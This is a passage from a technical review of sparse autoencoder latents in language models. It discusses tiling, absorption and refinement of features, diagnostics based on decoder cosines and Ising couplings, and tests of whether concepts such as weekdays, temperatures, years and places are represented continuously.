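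As the last row shows, once $k$ reaches $d$, the $d$ directions of a basis suffice with no error, or $2d$ latents if activations must be non-negative. The bound therefore doesn't conflict with the plateau found by Michaud and colleagues, whose dictionaries could activate as many latents as the manifold had dimensions. Varying intensity doesn't change the bound, because a span contains every multiple of its directions, so spans that cover the sphere of radius $t$ also cover all smaller ones to the same precision. The bound applies when fewer than $d$ active latents are available for the feature, which could easily happen with a small L0 and many features present at once.

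Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that the L1 penalty drives dictionaries towards tiling even where a basis is available, and this second claim does appear to conflict with the plateau. On the circle, a point at 45° between two axes needs activations summing to 1.41 if only the axis latents can fire, but only 1 if a latent points straight at it. They prove that, with a small enough penalty, rotating a spare latent towards the diagonal eventually lowers the loss, so a dictionary of only a basis and unused latents is not optimal. They sketch an argument, without a full proof, that the process continues until about $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$ latents cover the sphere and only one fires at each point.

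The proof assumes a fixed radius and, for every input, the best possible activations, whether or not an encoder could compute them. The second assumption appears to matter more here. With ideal activations, tiling with eight latents instead of four reduces the sum from 1.27 to 1.05 times the radius, at any radius. The saving therefore also exists for features of varying intensity, but an encoder with a single threshold per latent can't achieve it when the manifold is centred on the origin. The theorem and the experiments of Michaud and colleagues can both be right, because the theorem describes what the decoder could gain from tiling, while the experiments include the limits of the encoder.

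Dalili and Mahdavi present their result as the missing explanation for dilution in Llama. It explains why a dictionary might move away from capture, but it predicts shattering, where one latent fires per point. Dilution has many overlapping latents, so something else must account for the redundancy. The theorem also concerns the L1 penalty, which the TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries in the Llama test don't use.

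They illustrate their theory with a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions. Five ordinary kinds of dictionary with 256 latents, including TopK, spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents, so tiling can occur with several kinds of encoder. But these dictionaries had very little else to represent, so the experiment doesn't show how many latents a manifold would get if the dictionary also had to represent thousands of other features.

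*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that dictionaries split manifolds less often when each unit is a block of several dimensions, but they still split some. The split is almost always between exactly two blocks. These tend to represent nearly perpendicular components of the manifold instead of separate regions, so a split manifold is not always tiled.

### When to expect tiling

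These results suggest that continuity alone isn't enough for tiling. Tiling is most likely when the concept is common, when fewer latents can be active for it than the manifold has dimensions, and when the encoder can select a region of the manifold at every intensity that occurs. The last condition holds if intensity hardly varies, if the latents compete as in TopK, or if the manifold has a shared direction that scales with intensity. Without these conditions, a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary may well learn only a basis. Each latent would then fire on a broad part of the manifold, and widening the dictionary would not split it.

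The number of latents a large dictionary uses for tiling depends on two rates. Suppose the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents on it, and feature frequencies again follow the power law $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Michaud and colleagues show that if $\beta<\alpha$, latents accumulate on the common manifolds, and the number of features found, as a share of the dictionary's width, tends towards zero. If $\beta>\alpha$, this share settles at a constant. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, so ten times as many latents lower the loss by only 11%. If the loss plateaus early, however, $\beta$ is effectively infinite.

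The value of $\alpha$ is even less certain. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, latent frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which Michaud and colleagues infer an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative. They also give a highly speculative estimate of 0.07 to 0.34, based on how language models improve with size. That range lies above 0.05, but the comparison is relevant only if real manifolds resemble hollow spheres.

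Decoder directions give more direct evidence, since latents packed closely along one manifold should point almost the same way as their neighbours. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of every such latent was dead, so these pairs were not tiling anything at the end of training. This is evidence against thousands of latents crowding onto a simple curve. It is weaker evidence against tiling on a modest scale, because a circle needs 26 evenly spaced latents before neighbours exceed 0.97. This test would miss a dozen latents on a temperature scale, which would already look like a split into a dozen concepts.

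## Reading the cause from decoder directions and firing patterns

A dozen latents on a temperature scale are too few to show up as near-parallel directions, but a researcher who has identified a whole family of child latents can measure the cosine similarity of every pair, count the dimensions that the directions span, and record which latents fire together. Refinement, absorption and tiling should each produce a different combination of results.

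### Cosines in three idealised families

Suppose the latents of a family share a parent direction $p$ of length 1. Each adds a part of its own, also of length 1 and at right angles to $p$. If the latents tile a circle, these parts $u_i$ all lie in one plane and the decoder directions are $(p+u_i)/\sqrt{2}$. Two tiles that are an angle $\theta$ apart on the circle then have the cosine similarity

$$d_i\cdot d_j=\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}$$

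If the latents represent sub-concepts that never occur together, their specific components $c_i$ are orthogonal, so every pair of decoder directions has a cosine of 0.5. In absorption, the general latent points along $p$ and the specific one along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, so their cosine is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707.

| Family | Nearest pairs | Other pairs | Dimensions spanned (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
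| 8 tiles of a circle | 0.854 | 0.5, 0.146 and 0 | 3 |
| 16 tiles of a circle | 0.962 | from 0.854 down to 0 | 3 |
| 8 exclusive sub-concepts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 16 exclusive sub-concepts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 |
| General latent and absorbing latent | 0.707 | none | 2 |

The tiles stay within the three dimensions that contain $p$ and the circle's plane, however many there are. Each sub-concept adds a dimension.

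This calculation is idealised and assumes noise-free directions, but the shared direction has some empirical support. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found groups of GPT-2 latents that reconstruct weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century as circles. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components (the directions of greatest variation, in order), while the first corresponded to intensity. They suggest viewing the whole shape as a cone. A circle plus a shared direction forms a cone when both scale with intensity.

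Real decoder directions contain noise, so their exact rank is always high. A more useful measure is the fraction of their squared length that lies in a few dimensions. The best three-dimensional subspace contains all of the squared length for the eight tiles, but only 69% for the eight sub-concepts.

This method cannot classify a family of three, because three evenly spaced tiles have equal cosines, just as three sub-concepts do, and both sets span three dimensions. If the shared and individual parts have equal length, the cosines are 0.25 for tiles and 0.5 for sub-concepts. But if the tiles' shared part is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the circle's radius, their cosines are also 0.5. The two sets of directions are then identical apart from a rotation, so no analysis of the decoder can separate them.

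A fourth latent makes the similarities unequal on a circle, because opposite tiles are less similar than neighbours, but four tiles on a sphere can still be equally far apart.

Larger families can be ambiguous too. Sub-concepts may have a hierarchy of their own, such as two kinds of algebra and two kinds of geometry. If each latent's direction is the sum of three equal parts (one for mathematics, one for the branch and one for the topic), cosines are 0.67 within a branch and 0.33 between branches. A researcher might mistake this mixture of high and low cosines for tiling, but each topic has only one close neighbour, whereas each of four tiles on a circle has two equally close ones.

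The opposite mistake is also possible, because a continuous variable can span many dimensions. Michaud and colleagues mention manifolds that "ripple" through many dimensions even though a few numbers are enough to specify a position on them, and are unsure how dictionaries would treat them. The decoder directions that tile such a manifold could have a high rank and nearly equal cosines between all but the closest pairs.

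### Why an absorbed pair may look unrelated

The 0.707 figure for absorption applies when the general and specific features are equally strong. Suvorikova and colleagues allow the general feature to be $g$ times as strong, so the absorbing latent points along $c+gp$. They derive a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+g^2}$ between this latent and the specific feature's direction. It follows that the latent's cosine with the general direction is $g/\sqrt{1+g^2}$.

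The "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. In this formula, that means the general part is only about an eighth as long as the specific part. A search for similar directions would probably miss a parent and child latent with a cosine of 0.12.

In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, absorption stops the general latent from firing where the specific latent fires, even though the general feature is present. The specific latent has no such gap. Detecting this one-sided gap requires an independent record of where the general feature occurs, such as a probe trained on labelled examples or the parent latent from a smaller dictionary. The two latents' activations alone show only that they never fire together, which is also true of two mutually exclusive sub-concepts.

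### Nearest neighbours in trained dictionaries

In some Gemma Scope dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents have a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one that Michaud and colleagues inspected, none of these neighbours fired in a sample of more than 250 million tokens.

The latents that did fire were unusual, and many responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues have no explanation, but they wonder whether the dictionary had begun to tile a manifold during training, until two latents came so close that the sparsity penalty made one go dead. If so, the dead neighbours would be left over from tiling that did not last.

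If the tiles share a component as long as the circle's radius, 19 tiles rather than 26 are enough for neighbours to exceed a cosine similarity of 0.97. The search would still miss a circle with 16 tiles, whose neighbours reach only 0.962.

By contrast, when Michaud and colleagues trained a dictionary of 7,680 latents with an L1 penalty on one layer of the image classifier Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of the latents had a nearest neighbour with very high cosine similarity. They caution that these may be duplicates. Two copies of a latent that each fire at half strength have the same total activation as one at full strength, so an L1 penalty does little to remove the copy. Comparing when the latents fire would help show whether they are duplicates.

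Whether a cosine is unusually high depends on the dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), BatchTopK dictionaries trained on toy data with known features had the lowest average absolute cosine between latents when L0 matched the true average number of active features. At a higher or lower L0, latents mixed in parts of correlated features, which made directions across the whole dictionary more alike. A family of latents in such a dictionary could therefore have raised cosines without sharing a parent.

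Cosines between decoder directions also depend on the dictionary's design. *C2R* (2026) takes each latent's highest cosine with any other latent and averages these values across the dictionary. Dictionaries trained with an added term meant to reduce splitting and absorption had a clearly lower average than ordinary BatchTopK or Matryoshka dictionaries. The fixed values in the worked example are therefore poor cut-offs for real data, and the distribution of cosines among unrelated latents in the same dictionary is a better baseline.

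### From close neighbours to whole groups

Engels and colleagues used cosines to find groups of latents rather than single pairs. They reasoned that the sparsity penalty leads a dictionary to tile a circle with many latents, which then have high cosines with one another.

On toy data with two circles in perpendicular planes, clustering 64 latents by the angles between their directions recovered both circles. The researchers then divided roughly 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and found the circles for weekdays, months and years by looking through about half of the clusters.

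For a dictionary of 65,536 latents on layer 8 of the language model Mistral 7B, they used a simpler method. They linked each latent to the two most similar to it, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents each. They inspected roughly 2,000 of these and found weekdays and months again, but no other obvious cases.

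This method can find a circle because it doesn't require all members to be similar to each other. Opposite tiles in the eight-latent example have a cosine of 0, but a chain of neighbours with cosines of 0.854 connects them. A method that requires every pair to have a cosine above 0.5 would break the circle into pieces.

Grouping latents by chains of links is also error-prone. One missing link splits an open curve, such as a temperature scale, in two, and one stray latent that resembles members of two families can merge them. Engels and colleagues found that the number of links per latent made little difference to whether the weekday cluster appeared, but the cosine threshold was critical. All latents joined a single cluster when it was too low, and each latent ended up alone when it was too high.

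The similarity between neighbouring tiles also depends on the number of tiles. On a circle without a shared direction, neighbours have a cosine of 0.71 with eight tiles, 0.5 with six and 0 with four. A dictionary that captures the circle with a few latents along perpendicular axes therefore has no similar neighbours, and clustering by cosine is better at finding finely tiled manifolds. This may be one reason Engels and colleagues found so few multi-dimensional features, though they also consider that most such features may have more than two dimensions, or that there may not be many.

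*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) uses cosine similarity to map the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder for the same Inception-v1 layer. The map shows meaningful structure within the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families of features are much less distinct. Cosine similarity therefore helps somewhat in identifying which latents are neighbours within a family, but is little help in finding where the family ends.

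### What it means for latents to be coupled

Latents can also be grouped by when they fire. Leask and colleagues found that decoder similarity predicts firing similarity well for close matches between two dictionaries. Siblings within one dictionary, however, can have similar directions but fire on different inputs. For example, if latents tile a circle and only the one nearest the input fires, neighbours have the most similar directions but never fire together.

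Bhalla and colleagues analyse such records with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They reduce each latent's activation to $s_i=+1$ if it fires and $s_i=-1$ if it doesn't. The model then gives each pattern $s$ the probability

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires in general. With all other latents held fixed, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

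With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula. Let $P_{11}$ be the share of inputs on which both fire, $P_{00}$ the share on which neither does, and $P_{10}$ and $P_{01}$ the shares on which just one does. Then

$$J=\frac14\ln\frac{P_{11}P_{00}}{P_{10}P_{01}}$$

If each latent fires on 10% of inputs, they would coincide on 1% by chance:

| Inputs on which both fire | Coupling |
|---|---|
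| 5% | +0.71 |
| 1% | 0 |
| 0.1% | −0.63 |

With more latents, the model separates direct from indirect connections. For example, a latent for theorems and one for integrals may often fire together only because both tend to fire with a general mathematics latent. If the two are independent once we know whether the mathematics latent is firing, their coupling is zero even though their activations are correlated.

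This correction works only if the common cause has a latent. Suppose mathematics makes up 1% of the text, and two child latents each fire on an eighth of the mathematical text, independently of each other. They fire together 100 times as often as expected from their overall rates, so their coupling is positive on ordinary text, though it is zero on mathematical text alone. The model could account for this if a mathematics latent remained, but a clean split leaves none. The sign of a coupling can therefore depend on the texts in the sample as well as on the latents.

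Detecting negative couplings between rare latents also takes a lot of data. Two independent latents that each fire on one token in a thousand fire together about once per million tokens. Even in three million tokens, there is a 5% chance that they never fire together. Keeping only tokens on which at least one of them fires doesn't solve this, because independent latents would then seem to exclude each other almost perfectly.

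### Signs of capture and tiling

Bhalla and colleagues use the signs of the couplings to distinguish ways of representing a manifold. If a compact group captures it, the members fire together and their couplings are mostly positive. Shattering gives negative couplings because different latents respond to different regions. Dilution gives both signs, because latents for the same region fire together and those for distant regions exclude each other. They score each group by averaging over its pairs, counting a positive coupling as +1 and a negative one as −1. A group with many more latents than the manifold has dimensions counts as shattered if the average is strongly negative, and as diluted if it is near zero.

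On the circle with 24 latents, where six neighbouring latents fire at each point, each latent sometimes fires with ten others and never with the remaining 13. If couplings are positive for pairs that sometimes fire together and negative for pairs that never do, their average sign is −0.13, which fits dilution. Capture fits less well. Four latents that point both ways along two axes represent the circle exactly, but the two opposite pairs can never fire together because activations cannot be negative. Even if the other four pairs have positive couplings, the average sign is only 0.33, so an exact basis may look like a mixed group.

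Bhalla and colleagues fit the model by predicting each latent's state from the others, with a penalty that limits the number and size of the couplings. To group the latents, they look for communities with strong couplings of either sign, then check whether each community's activations have a low-dimensional structure. On their synthetic data, this method recovered the known manifolds even when no compact group of latents captured them.

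In a BatchTopK dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, the procedure found communities for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found one the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Such discoveries are useful, but Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping after training as an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several unrelated things blur the couplings.

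In the theory behind the method, a zero coupling is equivalent to independence given all other latents only if every firing pattern has some chance of occurring. TopK dictionaries fail this condition because exactly $k$ latents fire on each input, which makes most patterns impossible. BatchTopK, which Bhalla and colleagues used for the Llama search, fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch. For strict TopK, as in the synthetic test, the couplings are better understood as a useful summary of dependence than as an exact description of it.

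### Comparing five measures of similarity

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to decide which latents belong together:

- the cosine similarity of decoder directions
- conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent fires given that another does
- the correlation between activation strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents coincide with what their rates would predict
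- Ising couplings

One test used the top three latents for each of three manifolds in Llama (colours, days and temperature) to compare measures of similarity between latents. A good measure should be high for latents from the same manifold and low for latents from different ones. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three groups most clearly. Decoder cosines and activation correlations did not recover them.

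The comparison therefore rests on nine latents, with nine pairs within manifolds and 27 across manifolds. The selection may also have biased the comparison against cosines. If Bhalla and colleagues chose the latents as they did for the restricted R², they would have tended to avoid latents with similar directions. On a finely tiled circle, they would have skipped immediate neighbours, whose high cosines make clustering possible.

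This could explain why decoder cosines failed here even though Engels and colleagues had found weekday circles with them. Engels and colleagues used them to link each latent to its closest neighbours across a whole dictionary, whereas Bhalla and colleagues used them to test whether a few latents from one manifold resembled one another more than they resembled latents from other manifolds.

Latents that exclude each other have a conditional co-activation of zero, so a clear group under this measure must contain latents that often fire together. Since the measure succeeded on the nine latents, they were probably not a case of clean shattering, and the comparison gives little evidence of how well the measures would work in such a case. In principle, Ising couplings have the advantage there because they record exclusion as well as agreement.

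### A group need not be continuous

Negative couplings show that latents exclude each other but not why. Latents for exclusive sub-concepts never fire together, so in a large family of them the couplings have an average sign of −1, and the family would count as a shattered manifold by Bhalla and colleagues' numerical criteria. An absorbing latent and its general latent also exclude each other. Their definition starts from a group already suspected of representing a manifold, so it cannot confirm that the group does.

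Checking for low-dimensional structure helps only if the check uses the decoder directions. When latents fire one at a time, the activations of eight tiles span eight dimensions, just as those of eight sub-concepts do. Multiplying the activations by the decoder directions gives reconstructions that lie in three dimensions for the tiles but spread over eight for the sub-concepts. It therefore makes sense to use couplings to find the group and cosines between decoder directions to study its shape.

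The evidence for an ordered variable is stronger if decoder cosines and firing couplings put the latents in the same order. If a temperature scale is diluted across several latents, those with the most similar directions should also fire together most often, and both measures should fall as latents get further apart on the scale. For unordered sub-concepts, neither cosines nor couplings should arrange the latents along a line or a ring.

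Such a test should use inputs on which the concept varies. When Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries of different designs, decoder directions matched poorly, and activations on random text matched only slightly better. But activations on inputs from one particular manifold matched closely. So the order of latents along a manifold may recur between dictionaries even if the individual latents do not.

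Even a consistent order doesn't establish that the variable is continuous, because seven separate weekdays can also lie in a ring. Engels and colleagues point out that the weekdays in their reconstructions form clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. The decoder directions and firing patterns would be the same whether the model could represent positions between two days or only the days themselves, so distinguishing these cases requires tests on raw activations.

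The following signatures are predictions from the idealised cases, and few of them have had a direct test on families with a known cause.

| Explanation | Decoder directions | Firing patterns | Possible confounds | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical refinement | Similar cosines for all pairs, or clusters of close relatives; rank grows with the number of children | Exclusive sub-concepts have negative couplings and no consistent order | Composite latents; tiles of a rippling manifold; three tiles of a circle | At least four children, and more if a sphere is possible; enough text for chance coincidences to occur |
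| Absorption | The specific latent includes part of the general direction; cosine of 0.71 at equal strengths, but possibly near 0.1 | The general latent is silent or weak where the specific one fires; negative coupling if it is silent | Exclusive siblings; gaps with other causes; hedging | A labelled probe or a parent latent from a smaller dictionary; ablations to confirm |
| Tiling by shattering | Close neighbours and dissimilar distant pairs, in a ring or line; low rank | Usually one latent at a time; negative couplings | Separate categories in a ring or line; duplicates and dead latents | Inputs with many known values of the variable; raw activations between those values |
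| Tiling by dilution | Many overlapping neighbours; low rank | Neighbours fire together and distant latents exclude each other; mixed couplings | Ordered categories with blurred boundaries; a compact basis with opposite latents; an unsuitable L0 | As for shattering, plus a baseline from unrelated latents in the same dictionary |

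## Testing whether the underlying variable is continuous

The best-known tests on raw activations address continuity only indirectly. They ask whether a feature with several dimensions divides into simpler ones.

### Irreducible features

Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a function that gives each relevant input a point in a space of one or more dimensions. They call it *reducible* if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

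- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. The feature is then *separable*. Their suggested example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The inputs fall into two groups that never overlap, and $b$ is zero throughout one of them. The feature is then a *mixture*. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is *irreducible*.

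Real activations are too noisy for a strict yes or no, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is

$$S(f)=\min I(a;b)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. For two-dimensional features, they try 1,000 angles and estimate $I$ by sorting the points into a 40 × 40 grid. A value near zero means that the feature is nearly separable.

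The mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,\,c}\;P\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f+c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

In two dimensions, this measure is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow straight band. The vector $v$ and the number $c$ fix where the band lies, and $\epsilon$, usually 0.1, controls its width. In the synthetic examples, the band held 64% of the points for a likely mixture and 18% for a feature that was probably not a mixture.

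To find candidates, they took the 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents they had formed from decoder directions. They reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time, then averaged both scores over several two-dimensional projections. When they ranked the clusters by $S(1-M_\epsilon)$, the weekday cluster came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. When they combined the scores another way, weekdays and years hardly moved, but months fell to 105th.

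A high rank doesn't mean that the variable is continuous, as some idealised cases with $\epsilon=0.1$ show:

| Feature | Continuous? | Mixture index | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points spread evenly around a circle | yes | 0.22 | no |
| Seven equally common points on a circle | no | 0.29 | no |
| Eight equally common categories at right angles | no | 0.88 | no |
| Two independent coordinates spread evenly over a square | yes | 0.11 | yes |

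The mixture index easily distinguishes a ring from unordered categories that each have their own direction, so it can help tell refinement from tiling. But it hardly distinguishes a full circle from seven points on one. The strict definition would separate them, because a line through two of the seven points contains 2/7 of the probability, which makes the feature a mixture, but scatter around the points removes this sharp difference. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of the scores doesn't require continuity, though continuity would lower the mixture index further.

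The square shows the opposite mismatch. Its two coordinates are continuous, but the feature is reducible.

### Interventions on days and months

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use these circles. They asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", which gave 49 weekday and 144 month problems. The models are small and now fairly old:

| Model | Released | Weekday problems solved | Month problems solved |
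|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so a circle in the activations is no proof that the model computes with it.

For the other two models, the researchers found a plane in the activations at the question's day or month where the days or months lie on a circle. They then moved the activation to the position of another day or month on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers, the effect was almost as large as when they replaced the entire activation.

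The plane from the clustered latents worked too. At layer 8 of Mistral, it left the original answer's score 2.01 below the new answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. When the same two planes were used at layer 6, the plane from the latents still left the original answer's score 2.32 below the new one's, while the fitted plane left the two scores almost equal. The plane from the latents is therefore one that the model uses over several layers.

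These interventions move between seven or twelve known positions, so they can't show whether the positions in between mean anything. The researchers also placed activations across the plane and recorded which day Mistral ranked highest. The answer depended on the angle, but because they recorded only the top answer, the plane would divide into sectors whether or not the model represents a continuum.

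### Moving an activation between values

Bhalla and colleagues look at gradual changes in the output instead. Their interpolation test, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B (2024), works as follows:

1. Collect activations for many values of a concept, such as 150 temperatures in "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside".
2. Keep the principal components that explain 90% of the variance.
3. Divide the scale into 5 to 10 equal bins and compute the average activation, or centroid, of each.
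4. Mark 5 to 10 points on the straight line between each pair of successive centroids.
5. Shift the activation of a fixed prompt to each point in turn and record the probabilities of telling next words, such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning".

The probabilities changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the position affects what the model predicts, but it is weak evidence of a continuum, because a path between two separate categories can give the same result. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the difference between their scores changes steadily from $g$ to $-g$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The first answer then has the probability

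$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g(1-2t)}}$$

For $g=4$, the probability falls from 98% to 88%, 50%, 12% and 2% as $t$ increases in equal steps. The change is smooth, even though the halfway point has no meaning of its own in the calculation. For $g=20$, the probability drops from 98% to 2% between $t=0.4$ and $t=0.6$, which looks like a step. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how strongly the model separates the two answers.

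The result also depends on the layer. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven weekday centroids of Llama-3.1-8B and moved activations around it at a constant speed. At layer 28, near the output, the model's predictions changed fairly smoothly, in line with an earlier study by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues. At layer 2, the predictions hardly changed near each day's centroid and changed quickly between centroids. Later layers can amplify or suppress a difference introduced at layer 2, but little computation remains after layer 28.

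Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a tiny movement along the curve affects a late layer. The effect was larger between days than at them, by a factor of 3.7 in Llama, 6.7 in Mistral 7B and only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Seven smaller peaks remained when the researchers excluded day names from the predictions, so those names alone don't explain the pattern. Earlier work suggests that activations from real text tend to lie where the model is least sensitive to small changes. If so, they tend to lie at the seven days rather than between them. Gupta and colleagues caution that it is unclear how reliably low sensitivity identifies positions typical of real text.

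### Do real inputs fill the gaps?

An interpolation test needs to check whether ordinary inputs produce activations at the points along the path, because one can draw a path between any two groups of activations. In an experiment on an artificial language, *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) moves from the centre of one category of tokens to the centre of another, through regions that contain no tokens.

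The test should also compare the curved path with the chord, the straight line between the same endpoints. If the model represents a curve, points on the curve should match real activations better than points on the chord, which leaves the curve. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the chord between neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, so the two paths almost coincide. For days three apart, the midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. The curve would clearly do better there, but only because it passes through the two days in between, which it would also do if the days were separate categories.

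Leaving out some values avoids this problem. For temperature, a researcher could fit the curve without any prompts between 50 and 60 degrees, then check whether the curve's point for 55 is close to the real activation for 55 and leads to the same predictions. If it passes both checks and the chord does worse, the model's geometry extends to values that weren't used to fit the curve.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because the variable could still be continuous if the fitted curve was wrong. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a language model reading series of random numbers whose average and spread can both vary continuously. It fits one curve to the activations as the average varies at a fixed spread, and another as the spread varies at a fixed average. Combining the two curves does not correctly predict the activations for other pairs of values.

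### Days of the week

Weekdays have no values to leave out, so the test needs inputs that might lie between them. Engels and colleagues tried "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" at layer 30 of Mistral. The early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the model represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama with clock times, but they were small. If the ring represented time continuously, each day would take up about 51°, and going from noon to 11 pm would turn the activation by about 24°. The largest shift they measured was 6.3°, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the ring, based on the difference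 between "late" and "early" prompts, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring as the sentence became less certain.

To check ordinary text, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web excerpts that end in a weekday and analysed 32,799 of them. At first, the gaps between days seemed to be occupied, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other days and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which removes any shift that the preceding text causes in all seven days alike. The scatter fell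 to 0.23 radii, leaving seven clear clusters.

Without the correction, a plot could easily have suggested a continuous ring. If the scatter were normally distributed and equal in all directions, about 16% of a day's activations would lie past the midpoint towards a given neighbour before the correction, and about 0.3% after it.

But the excerpts may not include the inputs most likely to fill the gaps. English usually puts the time after the day, as in "Monday evening", and these models process text from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" can't reflect the word "evening". The clock-time experiment avoids this problem by putting the time first, and the gaps still weren't filled. For weekdays in these models, the evidence better supports seven separate positions on a circle.

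Finding a concept in the gap between two others wouldn't prove that the underlying variable is continuous. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. But a weekend is a category that includes both days, not a moment between them. Its position also fits a hierarchy, since the average of two child concepts lies between them.

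### Different answers at different levels

A concept can have a discrete part and a continuous one. Llama seems to represent the day on the ring and the hour mostly outside the ring's plane, where 99.8% of the variation between hours lies. Latents for separate days could then refine a "weekday" latent, while latents for morning, afternoon and evening might tile a continuous scale of hours.

Years are also a mixed case. Bhalla and colleagues used 199 years and describe their shape as a helix. In most of their dictionaries, some latents respond to the last digit and others carry information about the decade. If one turn of the helix is ten years, a digit latent covers the same position on every turn, and a decade latent covers one whole turn. A latent for years ending in 5 is then a tile on the circle of digits but not on the scale of years, because it fires for 1975, 1985 and 1995 but not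 for the years between them.

With this division, about 30 latents, ten for digits and 20 for decades, could also identify 200 years. In this sense, a year combines two simpler variables, like colour and shape in the earlier example of composites.

Tokenization could be a simpler explanation. Llama 3 models split numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1985" becomes "198" and "5". The activation comes from the last token, which is just the final digit. The digit latents may therefore respond to that token rather than to a position in time, and the decade latents to the token before it. Writing the years in words would help separate these possibilities.

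For places, Bhalla and colleagues used about 4,000 prompts of the form "The geographical coordinates {lat, lon} are in the country of" and describe the result as a hierarchical tree. The inputs are continuous, but the structure that they produce has branches. Both can be true if an activation has roughly the form

$$x=p_{\text{continent}}+c_{\text{country}}+q(\text{latitude, longitude})$$

where the first two terms jump at borders and $q$ changes gradually within them. A "Europe" latent that splits into France and Germany would then be a refinement, while a "France" latent that splits into north and south would be tiling. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that found latitude and longitude in model activations, so a continuous term is plausible.

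Coordinates, unlike weekdays, allow a direct test because a researcher can sample them as densely as needed. One could sample points from Paris to Berlin and measure how far the activation moves per kilometre. Under the formula above, it should move steadily within each country and jump at the border. There would be no sign of a continuous term if the activation moved only at the border, and no sign of separate countries if it moved at the same rate all the way.

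### Templates, samples and projections

The wording of a prompt can create the structure that the test is meant to find. The place prompts stop just before the name of a country, so the last activation may largely reflect the model's prediction of that name. This would favour separate branches even if the model also had a smooth map. Prompts that don't lead up to a country name would be a useful comparison. The weekday prompts of Bhalla and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they include a time of day ("It's {time} on day"), which adds continuous variation that may not belong to the weekday itself.

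A few centroids can also hide gaps. If the 150 temperatures are evenly spread across five bins, each centroid averages about 30 prompts. The model could represent everything below freezing as one category, and the centroids would still form a neat line. Plotting the individual activations in order would show whether they are evenly spread or bunched.

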